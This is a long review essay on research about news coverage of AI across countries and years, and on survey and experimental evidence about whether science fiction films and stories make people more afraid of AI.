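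Cools and colleagues cover the same newspaper as Fast and Horvitz for most of the same years, yet Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout. The results most likely differ because Cools and colleagues also included coverage of automation.

The subject of an article can matter as much as its date. *An acceptance divergence*, a study of autonomous cars in the European Union, found that negative sentiment was the most common in every group of media articles it examined. Some of these reported accidents, which are hard to describe in positive words. Articles about the development of the technology were more balanced. By contrast, *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that American newspapers were more optimistic than pessimistic about AI in the pandemic and that European ones were more balanced, though it examined only 35 articles.

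### How both can be true

The studies that found reporters trusting and those that found them critical largely measured different things. Brennen and Nielsen recorded what had prompted an article and who appeared in it, while Nguyen and Hekman checked whether it contained words such as "discrimination". An article about new hiring software that quotes the maker's chief executive at length, then adds a sentence about possible bias, would count as led by industry in the first study and as mentioning a risk in the second.

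Many real articles seem to have been like this. Chuan and colleagues observed that most articles that touched on ethics raised general questions in the title, introduction or last paragraph, without discussing any particular problem. *AI in the Headlines* judged coverage of AI ethics fairly realistic and practical but shallow. If such remarks became more common, the press would look more critical in a study that counts words, but it would rely on companies about as much as before.

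Reporters who rely on industry sources can spread alarm as well as promises, because some of the loudest warnings about AI came from people who ran technology companies. Musk appeared in 12% of the British articles that Brennen and Nielsen studied. In Imbrie and colleagues' data, articles with the Killer Robots frame mentioned him more than any other person.

The timing of the warnings complicates the best evidence that the press was alarmist, which is the tripling of articles about loss of control. The Killer Robots frame peaked as a share of AI articles in 2015, a year of heavy campaigning against autonomous weapons, and had become the rarest of the four frames by 2020. Its search terms included "human control", "threat to humanity" and "existential risk", so it overlaps with what Fast and Horvitz measured. Their data end in May 2016, soon after that peak, and the steep rise might have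 looked more like a spike with four more years of data. However, Chuan and colleagues found threats in a larger share of articles in 2018 than in any earlier year of their study, though their sample came mostly from the New York Times, the newspaper where the Killer Robots frame was most common.

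## Has coverage darkened since ChatGPT, and does it differ by region?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within half a year newspapers that had seldom mentioned AI were covering it constantly. The share of coverage about danger also grew, but favourable articles still outnumber unfavourable ones in most counts, including those from 2025. North American newspapers write more negatively about AI than newspapers in China, India and the Gulf, but they also seem to write more negatively about other subjects.

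### Six months before and six months after

The closest before-and-after comparison is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, by Igor Ryazanov, Carl Öhman and Johanna Björklund. To study what the broad public reads, they took a list of the most visited English-language news sites and dropped those that require a subscription. This left 18 sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and The Times of India, but not the New York Times, on which much of the earlier evidence depends. Google searches of these sites found 5,846 articles mentioning AI that were published between June 2022 and May 2023. The average number of articles per month rose from 132 before ChatGPT's release to 842 after it.

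A program then labelled the situations described in each sentence about AI, using a database of typical situations and the roles in them. The word "warning", for example, signals a situation with a speaker and a topic, so the program can distinguish artists who warn about AI from an AI that warns about floods. Simple sentiment software would score both as negative.

The roles of "AI" hardly changed after ChatGPT's release, and it was still most often a tool. "ChatGPT" had different roles, because people in the articles asked it things and it answered. In *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, Graves-Sandriman (2026) found something similar in 240 British articles about generative AI from 2023. These articles presented the technology as humanlike, which articles about big data had not done. Articles on both technologies described them as revolutionary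 and important, so these descriptions may be standard for anything new in computing.

The larger change was in language about danger:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Articles with any danger language | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger as a share of all labelled situations | 1.76% | 2.19% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of danger | 31–35% | 64–67.5% |
| Danger sentences with a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13–16% | 28–30.5% |

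The ranges in the last two rows show the results of two coders, who each read 200 danger sentences from either period.

The first row is the weakest evidence because the average article also mentioned AI more often after the release, 11.8 times compared with 8.8 before. If each mention had the same independent chance of including danger language as before, the share of articles containing it would have risen to about 47% (1 − 0.623^(11.8/8.8)), which is higher than the actual share.

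Longer discussions of AI can't explain the other rows. The third row matters most because it shows how often AI is the source of the danger. Some danger sentences are positive about AI, such as those about software that catches fraudsters, and the coders classed them that way. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of danger sentences before ChatGPT's release and about two-thirds afterwards. Combined with the second row, this means AI was the danger in about 0.6% of labelled situations before the release (1.76% × 0.33) and about 1.4% afterwards (2.19% × 0.66), roughly two and a half times the earlier share.

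Some of that growth may come from a change in which sites were writing about AI. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles date from before ChatGPT's release, and the five Indian sites had published very little about AI until then. The danger figures pool all the sites, so the difference before and after the release is partly a difference between newsrooms. Ryazanov and colleagues don't claim to have shown that ChatGPT caused the change, despite their paper's title.

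Much of the new danger was mundane, as coders found more sentences about AI-assisted fraud and abuse, including exam cheating and sophisticated email scams. Newspapers were also partly reporting other people's alarm, as they had in 2015. Warnings tripled as a share of the labelled situations, and a warning in a news article usually comes from someone other than the reporter. The period also includes March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause in developing the most powerful systems.

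### Anxious headlines

Sanguinetti and Palomo (2024), in *An Alien in the Newsroom*, examined the same twelve months in 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers, one national and one regional from each of five countries. Positive headlines outnumbered negative ones before and after ChatGPT's release, but the positive share fell by 26% of its earlier value and the negative share rose by 59%.

Sanguinetti and Palomo distrusted these sentiment scores and built an "AI anxiety" index from nine features of a headline. These include making AI the grammatical subject, giving it a verb that normally describes people, mentioning an uncertain future, asking questions and naming few real people or places. They combined the features using principal component analysis, which condenses many related measurements into a few, and rescaled the result from 0 to 10. By this index, anxiety fell 7% in the national newspapers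 and rose 61% in the regional ones. Sanguinetti and Palomo suggest that it rose in the regional papers because their newsrooms had less expertise and were reacting to a sudden fashion.

The 61% increase for regional newspapers probably exaggerates the change. Before the release, La Voz de Galicia in Spain, whose headlines were calm, supplied 79 of roughly 100 regional headlines. Its number of headlines then doubled, while that of Münchner Merkur in Germany grew almost 38-fold. La Voz's share of regional headlines fell from about three-quarters to about a third. That would have raised the average across headlines even if no newspaper had changed its style. Sanguinetti and Palomo discuss separate increases for four of the five regional newspapers, and all four, at 16% to 59%, are smaller than the increase for the group.

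The index also depends on Sanguinetti and Palomo's view that AI's independence from people is a misconception, so it treats a headline in which AI acts like a person as a sign of anxiety. That view was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now that some systems carry out long tasks by themselves. A headline saying that an AI booked the wrong flight would score as anxious on this feature, but it could be a plain statement of fact.

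Evidence from Sweden is consistent with the findings on danger sentences. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), coders sorted articles by whether their main argument concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or neither. Most concerned neither. From January 2023, articles about short-term risks increased sharply. Articles about long-term risks, such as one accusing AI companies of playing Russian roulette, increased modestly.

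### American newspapers were already cautious

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) provides a good baseline for coverage in the American elite press before ChatGPT. It analyzes 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles by hand, with high agreement.

Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. Ninety per cent focused on the present, usually on a product already in use. The most common complaint, found in 53%, was that AI didn't work well enough. Only five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Disappointment with AI was more common than grand promises, which usually took up a sentence or two and came from people with a stake in the product.

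Before ChatGPT, the newspapers had described AI as useful but overrated, and a columnist who thinks a machine is clumsy has little reason to fear it. Once chatbots could write a convincing email, that criticism became somewhat less convincing, and fraud and cheating became more plausible. Coverage can therefore become more worried because reporters think the technology is more capable. A simple scale from negative to positive would not capture this.

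Coverage of AI in these newspapers had also peaked in 2019 and then declined, so it was low in the year before ChatGPT. Comparisons that start from that year make the later growth look especially steep.

### Who gets quoted

An article's tone varied greatly with the people it cited. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles whose only sources had a stake in the AI product emphasised benefits, compared with 12% of articles with no such source. Politicians, former employees of technology companies and activists appeared mostly in critical articles, though only eight articles cited an activist.

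The sources may not have caused the whole difference, since a reporter's subject also affects whom the reporter calls. But the subject doesn't fully determine what the reporter writes. Among New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake in the product, 38% still emphasised costs, because the reporters supplied the criticism themselves. The share at the Wall Street Journal was 7%.

Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied quality newspapers and tabloids in Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States from November 2020 to November 2022. Business people and scientists were prominent among the speakers, and journalists often provided the context themselves. The most common frames, progress and economic consequences, were mostly in favour of AI, while ethics received little attention.

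Their comparison of methods helps in interpreting later studies. Software that looked for names underestimated the role of journalists and overestimated that of politicians, because an article can name a politician without reporting their views. Ryazanov and colleagues found more language about leadership after ChatGPT and concluded that leaders had become more important in the discussion. But their program was picking up titles such as "CEO", so the result shows that leaders appeared more often and is weaker evidence of whose opinions the articles carried.

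Industry still seems to dominate coverage after ChatGPT. Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who co-wrote the British study that called the coverage industry-led in 2018, acknowledged "plenty of sensationalist coverage" of killer robots and existential risk, but said that the research on the whole still showed industry sources leading (Nielsen, 2024). In 2025 chief executives were the most visible and most consistently positive commentators on AI, according to a study by the media-analysis company CARMA, reported in Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*.

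### How much of the coverage is about extinction?

The best measurement comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which covers news from 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The study used the language model GPT-4o to identify which of 42,853 articles reported an effect of AI, summarize each harm in one sentence, and assign it to a category. GPT-4o found at least one harm in 16,312 articles, or 38% of the total.

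The second column below gives the published shares, and the third gives them as shares of all the articles. An article can appear in several rows.

| Harm | Share of articles reporting a harm | Share of all articles |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and the economy | 25.3% | 9.6% |
| Deception and manipulation | 18.5% | 7.0% |
| Privacy | 13.6% | 5.2% |
| Discrimination and bias | 13.0% | 4.9% |
| Extinction or loss of control | 7.2% | 2.8% |
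| Damage to the environment | 1.9% | 0.7% |

The extinction row includes articles about the end of the human race, as well as articles about AI that escapes control and starts a war or that works against human interests. Even with this broad definition, harm to jobs and the economy came up about three and a half times as often.

About 7% of articles about AI's harms mention the subject, compared with 3% of all articles about AI. Neither figure measures how much space the articles gave it.

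The model's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 0.60 out of 1. The researchers dropped categories in which it found less than 70% of the real cases. In several of those they kept, little more than 60% of the cases it identified matched the human coders' labels. Missed cases and false positives partly cancel out in the totals. For example, if the model found 70% of the real cases of extinction and 65% of the cases it identified were right, the measured share of 7.24% would imply a true share of about 6.7% (7.24% × 0.65 / 0.70).

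In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used seven categories of risk. One of them, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", accounted for 20% of the American articles that reported harm. This category includes both a chatbot whose safeguards are easy to break and a machine that destroys civilisation, so the 20% doesn't measure how much of the coverage was about loss of control.

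Within this category, left-leaning American outlets wrote mostly about systems that weren't capable or robust enough, while right-leaning outlets wrote mostly about mass harm and extinction. Across all countries, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* similarly found extinction or loss of control in 9.1% of the harm articles from right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those from left-leaning ones.

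Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets had taken up bias too, which may reconcile this result with the earlier finding that liberal outlets were more averse to AI because of social bias. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles on AI harms, against 24.9% for left-leaning outlets. The two groups wrote about different victims and had nearly opposite worries, which a count of articles about bias would not show. Right-leaning outlets complained that chatbots were unfair to conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the American founding fathers as people of colour. Left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour and on a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial-recognition error.

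The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons or climate change appeared in all three newspapers, though this doesn't show that they were frequent. Articles that warn of catastrophe can also treat AI as inevitable, which João Magalhães, one of the researchers, thinks was the newspapers' real fault. In his view, this served the interests of the big technology companies and gave too little space to people who wanted to resist AI.

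### Counts from 2024 to 2026

The first six months after ChatGPT were unusual, and later counts show less alarm than those months would suggest. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. More than three-quarters were neutral, 18.3% were positive and 5.1% were negative. There were thus three or four positive headlines for every negative one, a slightly more favourable ratio than Fast and Horvitz found in the New York Times before 2016, though they rated the optimism of articles and this study rated the language of headlines.

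Business news probably accounts for much of the positive tone. Two of the five main themes were investment and market forecasts, and a headline predicting growth in the AI chip market is positive regardless of how AI affects people. Danish journalism shows a similar effect. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) coded 498 articles by hand and found 47% positive and 32% neutral. All of them were about AI in companies, so one would expect them to discuss cost savings rather than human extinction.

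CARMA's study for 2025 covered 12,000 articles from 500 outlets and classed 57% as positive. CARMA sells its analysis to companies that care about their reputations. Its count could still be right, but it depends heavily on how CARMA defines "positive". By sentiment alone, the headline study classed only a third as many as positive in an overlapping period. The gap could come from analysing whole articles, the choice of outlets or a coding rule that leaves little room for neutrality.

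Studies of themes in the American elite press give a more troubled picture. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis, examined 300 articles from the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and the Washington Post and concluded that they had moved beyond early optimism about technology. Concerns in the articles included disinformation, lost jobs, biased algorithms, environmental costs and existential risk. *Framing Generative AI* (2026), a content analysis of the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, found that society and the economy were the areas of life that articles discussed most. Neither result measures tone, because a newspaper can cover lost jobs regularly and still publish more positive stories than negative ones.

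The 2026 data are still thin. CARMA's *Perceptions of AI* (2026) covers 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets from January to June 2026. Its title describes a shift from AI as a "productivity tool" to AI as "strategic infrastructure", and it separately discusses military uses and a backlash among young adults. If that describes the coverage well, coverage has moved closer to the national power frame, which was already the most common of the four that Imbrie and colleagues counted before 2021.

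These studies can't be combined into a single trend from 2022 to 2026 because they differ in outlets, units and definitions. Coverage darkened in the first half of 2023 on two measures. To find out whether it has darkened further or partly recovered since then, someone would need to repeat one of the earlier counts with the same newspapers and rules.

### The morals of 8,924 articles

For regional differences, the most detailed evidence comes from Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*. They cite an earlier comparison of 12 countries by Ittefaq and colleagues (2025), which also found North American news relatively negative, and set out to discover why. They collected English-language articles from 12 news organisations between January 2022 and September 2024:

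| Region | News organisations | Articles about AI |
|---|---|---|
| North America | Wall Street Journal, New York Times, Washington Post, Globe and Mail | 2,832 |
| China | South China Morning Post, China Daily | 1,686 |
| India | The Times of India, Hindustan Times, The Hindu | 3,167 |
| Middle East | The National, Gulf News, Al Jazeera English | 1,239 |

They had GPT-4o name each article's three central topics and kept only the articles for which AI was one of them. This removed articles that mentioned AI only in passing and articles about Air India, which is also abbreviated "AI". They drew 1,000 of the rejected articles from each region for comparison.

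Piper and Pearman then gave each article to two language models, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, and asked for the moral of the story in one sentence. Next, each model reduced such sentences to one to three keywords each. For an article about a bank whose chatbot misled customers, the moral might be that companies should test new tools before relying on them, and the keywords might be "responsibility" and "caution". The researchers rotated eight versions of the question so that its wording would not decide the result.

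North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than articles from elsewhere to have a cautionary moral. A moral counted as cautionary if its keywords included at least one of 13, such as "risk", "privacy" or "ethics". Ten others, such as "progress" and "efficiency", marked stories of innovation. In North America, "skepticism", "greed" and "exploitation" were unusually common, and "prosperity" and "cooperation" were unusually rare.

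Some of the keywords don't reliably indicate caution. The list includes "trust" and "security," so an article praising software that protects a power grid could count as a warning. Such errors would inflate the cautionary share everywhere, but they would distort the regional gap only if they were more common in one region than another.

### A dislike of AI, or of everything?

Piper and Pearman's most interesting result concerns the articles that weren't about AI:

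| Negative articles | North America | Other three regions |
|---|---|---|
| About AI | 33.1% | 12.8–14.7% |
| About other subjects | 40.8% | 14.9–24.5% |

North American newspapers were more negative than the others in both rows, but they were less negative about AI than about other subjects. Studies of the years before ChatGPT lacked this comparison with other subjects. It suggests that the gloomy tone of a Washington Post article about AI owes a good deal to the newspaper's general tone.

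Piper and Pearman also compared articles with the same sentiment. The regional gap in cautionary morals shrank from 15.1 points to 5.0, and it stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 whichever newspaper they left out. The remaining gap came from China and India, since Middle Eastern articles were as likely as North American ones with the same sentiment to have a cautionary moral.

However, the wording of the sentiment question given to the models weakens this second test. The published versions ask how the story represents AI, or for the "emotional tone or evaluative stance of AI in the story", which is closer to tone toward AI than to sentiment. If a newspaper is cautious because it disapproves of AI, adjusting for that disapproval will shrink the caution. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 is therefore to be expected under either explanation.

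The main remaining evidence for a general habit of negativity is the 40.8%, which has a similar problem. The appendix prints no separate question for the comparison articles. If the models were asked how AI appears in an article about an election, it is hard to know what their answers measured. The comparison articles also came from a search for "AI", so they aren't a fair sample of all news. The general explanation is still plausible, since other research has found American headlines on all subjects growing more negative, but this study's figures support it less firmly than they appear to.

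The two models also ranked the most frequent keywords quite differently. Piper and Pearman measured the similarity of the rankings on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical) and found 0.32 for the top ten keywords and 0.40 for the top hundred. Human readers judged 96% of GPT-4o's keywords and 82% of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, so the differences seem to come more often from reasonable alternative word choices than from mistakes.

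The share of articles classed as cautionary depends on the model used to classify them as well as on the newspapers. The odds that Gemini would find a cautionary moral were about twice those for GPT-4o, a difference almost as large as that between North American and Chinese newspapers before the adjustment. The regional gap is more reliable because it appeared with each model separately.

### Governments, owners and editors

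Two news organisations can't represent Chinese journalism, especially when both publish in English. China Daily is a state newspaper for foreign readers, and the Chinese government, which promotes AI as a national achievement, has an interest in how the paper covers it. Al Jazeera, in the Middle Eastern group, depends on funding from Qatar. Piper and Pearman attribute the regional differences to journalistic conventions and don't discuss who owns or controls the outlets.

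State control is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the three Indian newspapers are privately owned and were also far less negative about AI than the North American ones. State control could also make a newspaper more positive about every subject that reflects on the government, not just AI, and in these data that would look the same as a regional convention. Comparing China Daily with the South China Morning Post, a commercial newspaper in Hong Kong, would help separate the two explanations, and Piper and Pearman have published the data for each article.

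The choice of newspapers also matters within North America. Before ChatGPT, costs dominated in 50% of the Washington Post's articles and 27% of the Wall Street Journal's, according to Vicsek and colleagues. That 23-point difference is larger than the 18-to-20-point gap in negative AI articles between North America and the other regions, although the two studies measured different things. The Wall Street Journal supplied 39% of Piper and Pearman's North American articles. With fewer of them, North American coverage would probably have looked even more negative.

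*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* examined 18,032 articles from 15 outlets in Europe, Asia, North America and the Middle East. It found that language describing AI as having a humanlike mind also varied more by outlet and editorial culture than by region.

The harms that news articles report also differ by country. Allaham and colleagues compared six countries and found social, economic and environmental harms in 44.6% of South African articles about AI harms and 28.9% of Indian ones. Misuse by criminals and propagandists was most prominent in Australia (38.6%) and least prominent in the United States (31.1%). The team could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles it identified, partly because of paywalls, so these figures describe freely available news.

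Such percentages can make coverage in a generally optimistic region look fearful. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, 9.0% of the European and Middle Eastern articles that reported a harm were about extinction or loss of control, the highest share of any region. Yet CARMA's 2025 study described Europe as cautious and the Middle East and North Africa as treating AI as an opportunity for development. The two findings are compatible because the 9.0% leaves out articles that report no harm. If one region reports harms in half of its AI articles and another in a fifth, the same 9.0% means that extinction or loss of control comes up in 4.5% of all AI articles in the first region and 1.8% in the second.

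## Do films and novels make people more afraid of AI?

Survey results are mixed on whether people who watch more science fiction are more afraid of AI. In a national American sample they were very slightly more afraid, but in two smaller surveys people who knew more robot films felt better about robots. Researchers have run few experiments to test whether the films cause these differences, and most of those involved friendly robots. The claim that fiction frightens people is therefore largely untested, and the evidence so far gives little reason to expect a large effect. Almost all of that evidence concerns films and television, though one experiment used a short story.

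### How a story could change a fear

Three mechanisms could link stories to fear of AI: cultivation, availability and familiarity. They predict different things.

Cultivation means that repeated exposure to media gradually shifts a person's beliefs about the world. The communication scholar George Gerbner developed the idea to explain why people who watched a lot of television, where violent crime is common, tended to think the real world more dangerous than light viewers did. Applied to AI, it predicts that fear changes slowly with the total amount of viewing, that a single film hardly matters, and that the direction of the change depends on what the films show. If about half of the films with an AI make it a villain, as Stat Significant's count suggests, someone who watches all of them gets a mixed message, though a person who watches only *Star Wars* should come to expect robots to be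 loyal.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, and called this availability. Someone who can picture Skynet's nuclear war in detail, but has never pictured a faulty loan program, may think the war more likely. A single vivid film could have this effect, even on people who know its images only from jokes and posters. The effect should be strongest when something has just reminded someone of the film.

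If robots are unsettling because they are strange, familiarity with fictional ones should instead make people less uneasy. *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them* (Riek, Adams and Robinson, 2011) connects this idea with the psychologist Gordon Allport's contact theory, which holds that contact with members of a group reduces prejudice against it. Allport expected this mainly when the groups meet as equals with a common goal, and films about hostile robots don't meet those conditions. Read strictly, his theory therefore predicts that only likeable robots reduce unease. If mere exposure is enough, hostile ones should reduce it too.

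All three mechanisms could operate in the same person. Someone might be fond of R2-D2 and still think first of Skynet when military AI comes up. A survey that produces one figure for all of science fiction combines these effects, which may cancel out.

### Are heavy viewers more afraid?

In 2010, Riek and colleagues surveyed 287 people, 132 at an immersive film event in London and 155 online. Respondents completed an 11-item scale of negative attitudes toward robots and marked which of 12 robot films they had seen. People who had seen more of the films tended to be less negative, with a correlation of −0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 41% of the people who had seen more of the films than the typical respondent would be more negative than typical, compared with 59% of those who had seen fewer.

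Three films with sympathetic robots, *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E*, each had a small link with better attitudes. These results are less reliable than the overall one because testing twelve films separately makes a false positive more likely. Riek and colleagues say they corrected for this, but their published test statistics match uncorrected results, and after the usual correction none of the three links would be significant. None of the films they classed as negative portrayals had a significant link with attitudes in either direction, but they included *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* in this group even though its robot boy only wants his mother's love.

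A Penn State University study of 379 adults aged 60 to 86 had similar results. Green reports in *Movies May Ease Fear of Robots, Study Finds* that the researchers asked participants to name up to three films with robots, then asked how they felt about those robots. People who could name more films viewed robots in general more favourably and were more willing to use one, whatever the fictional robots were like. Even the Terminator seemed to improve attitudes, though sympathetic, humanlike robots seemed to improve them most.

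In the study, 160 people named one robot film, 129 named two and 90 named three. Because everyone named at least one, the researchers could not compare them with people who named none. Recall is also a doubtful measure of exposure, because an older person who can list three robot films may simply have a better memory, or a stronger interest in machines, than one who can list only one.

Yuhua Liang and Seungcheol Austin Lee (2017) found the opposite. In a 2015 survey of 1,541 American adults, people who watched more science fiction were more afraid of autonomous robots and AI. This is the best sample of the three because the survey drew people at random from the national population instead of recruiting volunteers. Respondents rated how often they watched science fiction on a seven-point scale, according to Pintér (2026) in *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The Social Impact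 of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction"), a Hungarian review of the research. About 26% reported moderate or high fear.

*The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy* (Bo, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh, 2025) reports an extremely weak correlation, 0.06, between watching science fiction and fear of AI. Assuming a bell curve, about 52% of the heavier viewers would be more afraid than the typical respondent, compared with 48% of the lighter viewers. The result is statistically significant (p = .03) because the sample is large, but that doesn't make the effect important. If science fiction were a major source of fear, we would expect a much larger gap between people who watch it constantly and people who never do.

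The surveys may disagree because their questions differed. Riek and colleagues asked about robot films and about attitudes to dealing with robots. Liang and Lee asked about science fiction of every kind, including stories with no AI in them, and about fear of machines that act on their own. Someone could be happy to have a robot at home and still be afraid of autonomous weapons.

A later national survey suggests that how much science fiction people watch matters less to their views of AI than whether they also follow technology news or talk about technology. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022), a representative panel of Americans described AI in their own words, and 11% mentioned science fiction, such as *The Terminator* or *Star Trek*. According to Pintér, science fiction viewing alone did not predict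 support for AI. Fans who also followed technology news were more supportive, while those who often talked about technology with others were less supportive.

Nader and colleagues (2024) asked Americans where they got their information about AI. Bo and colleagues report that those who named entertainment were 1.39 times more likely to believe that AI could take their jobs. People can believe AI is capable of this without being afraid of it, and the belief looks less distorted now than it did when Nader's team asked.

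### The problem of taste

None of these surveys can show that films changed anyone's mind, because people choose what they watch. Riek and colleagues acknowledge that people who enjoy science fiction are probably already interested in technology, and so find it easier to imagine living with robots.

Suppose a survey covers 100 technology enthusiasts and 100 other people. The enthusiasts watch more science fiction, and 20% of them are afraid of robots, compared with 50% of the others. Even if the films have no effect on anyone, the survey would show that people who watch more science fiction tend to be less afraid of robots.

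| Group | Frequent viewers | Of these, afraid | Rare viewers | Of these, afraid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 70 | 14 | 30 | 6 |
| Others | 30 | 15 | 70 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 29 | 100 | 41 |

Frequent viewers are much less likely to be afraid, at 29% against 41%, which could be misread as evidence that films ease fear. If the films instead raised the share of frequent viewers who are afraid by 10 percentage points in both groups, the survey would show 39% against 41%, and the researchers would probably report no effect. People's taste in films can therefore make films seem to reduce fear when they have no effect, or hide the fear they do cause. It could also make films look harmful, if people who are already worried about AI watch more films about it.

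Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing people who are alike in other ways. Liang and Lee controlled for demographic characteristics, and the link with fear remained. But people of the same sex, age, education and income can still differ greatly in how much they like gadgets.

Another difficulty is that most Americans have seen some of these films. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS poll in which only 19% of Americans said they had seen none of several AI films, such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. Surveys therefore mostly compare people who have seen a few such films with people who have seen many. If the first frightening film a person saw caused all the added fear, both groups would already be afraid, and the comparison would not detect the effect.

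### Experiments with friendly robots

In an experiment, researchers choose at random who reads the story, so each group should contain a similar number of enthusiasts. Martina Mara and Markus Appel used this method for *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015). Their 75 participants met Telenoid, a humanlike robot for talking to people at a distance. Beforehand, some read a short story about the robot, some read an information leaflet about it, and the rest read nothing.

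The experiment tested whether a story could reduce the "uncanny valley" effect, the unease that people tend to feel when a machine looks almost human. OnFiction (2015) reports that people who had read the story found the robot less eerie and more appealing than those who had read the facts or nothing. *Tell Me Your Story, Robot* (Mara, Appel and colleagues), which appears to describe the same experiment, adds that the story also made people see the robot as more useful and made them more willing to adopt it.

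This is good evidence for familiarity, and the comparison with the leaflet strengthens it. Readers of the leaflet had also learned about the robot in advance, so the story must have had an effect that the information alone did not. But each group had only 25 people, if the groups were equal in size, and the story was about the same robot they were going to meet. The result doesn't show whether reading Asimov in one's youth would have the same effect on meeting a different robot decades later.

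In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch a whole film, either *Robot and Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief makes friends with his care robot, or *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. Students who watched the robot film reported a clearer idea of what care robots are than the others did, by a full point on a five-point scale, and the difference was still there two weeks later.

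The film did not make the students noticeably more willing to use such a robot. The difference was 0.16 points, with a margin of error of about half a point, so the film may have had a modest effect in either direction. Appel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that science fiction leads to greater acceptance. They infer an indirect effect because the film gave students a clearer idea of the robots, those with a clearer idea felt that the robots suited their principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one.

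Only the first link in that chain is experimental. Students were randomly assigned to see the film, but not to have a clear idea or to feel a personal connection, so the later links have the same problem of taste as the surveys. The measure of clarity is also close to a test of whether students had followed the plot. One item was "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people", and those who saw the film had just watched a robot do such chores for an hour and a half. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a technology might put some people off, which would explain why overall willingness didn't rise.

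Both experiments used friendly robots, so neither tests whether hostile ones frighten people. Appel and colleagues say that films about human hubris might give worse results. *Portrayals and Perceptions of Cinematic Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis by Dorfling (2020), provides some evidence on *I, Robot* (2004), in which a central computer tries to take over for humanity's own good. It also covers *Chappie* (2015), about a police robot who becomes conscious. Viewers' attitudes changed right after the films, but only briefly, and the films had little impact on their fears and expectations. Viewers used the films mainly to picture ideas about AI that they already had from elsewhere.

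Some studies that sound like experiments have nothing to compare their results with. In 2024 Kumar and Rukmini showed science fiction to 128 engineering students, gave them an article to read and then asked for their views. About half expected that living with superintelligent machines would make society more anxious. Pintér points out that nobody knows what the students thought beforehand, so the films may not have changed their views.

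The same story may also affect people differently depending on what they already believe. In an online experiment with 652 people, Igartua (2022) found that a story whose main character was positive about AI led readers to identify more with that character only if they were already positive about AI. A main character with mixed feelings had this effect only on readers with negative views. Since people who identified more with the character also tended to change their attitudes more, stories may be better at strengthening opinions than at reversing them. The average change in attitude across all readers could then be close to zero even if positive readers became more positive and negative readers more negative.

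### Films and killer robots

The most direct test of frightening fiction concerns weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and newspapers often illustrate the subject with pictures from films. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter wanted to know whether such associations affected public opinion, as they explain on Good Authority, a political science site. According to Pintér, their survey experiment used a representative sample of 1,000 Americans in 2013 and tested four possible effects:

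| Possible effect | What it would mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The way the question presents the weapons changes people's answers | Not significant |
| Priming | Thinking about science fiction first changes their answers | Not significant |
| Literacy | People who watch more science fiction are more opposed | Strong link, especially after thinking about science fiction |
| Messaging | Fans of frightening series are more opposed than fans of hopeful ones | Partly supported |

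An experimenter can control only the first two effects, and neither appeared. This agrees with survey data, discussed by Carpenter on the blog Duck of Minerva, in which support for a campaign against the weapons was the same whether or not its name included "killer robots". Carpenter concluded that the weapons themselves frighten people, whatever they are called.

The last two results compare people by what they had chosen to watch. Viewers of films like *The Terminator* were more likely to oppose the weapons than viewers of *Star Trek*, but the two audiences may have differed in politics or temperament before they saw either. The link between viewing and opposition was stronger among people who had first thought about science fiction. This is better evidence for availability, because a reminder can only bring examples to mind for people who already have some in memory.

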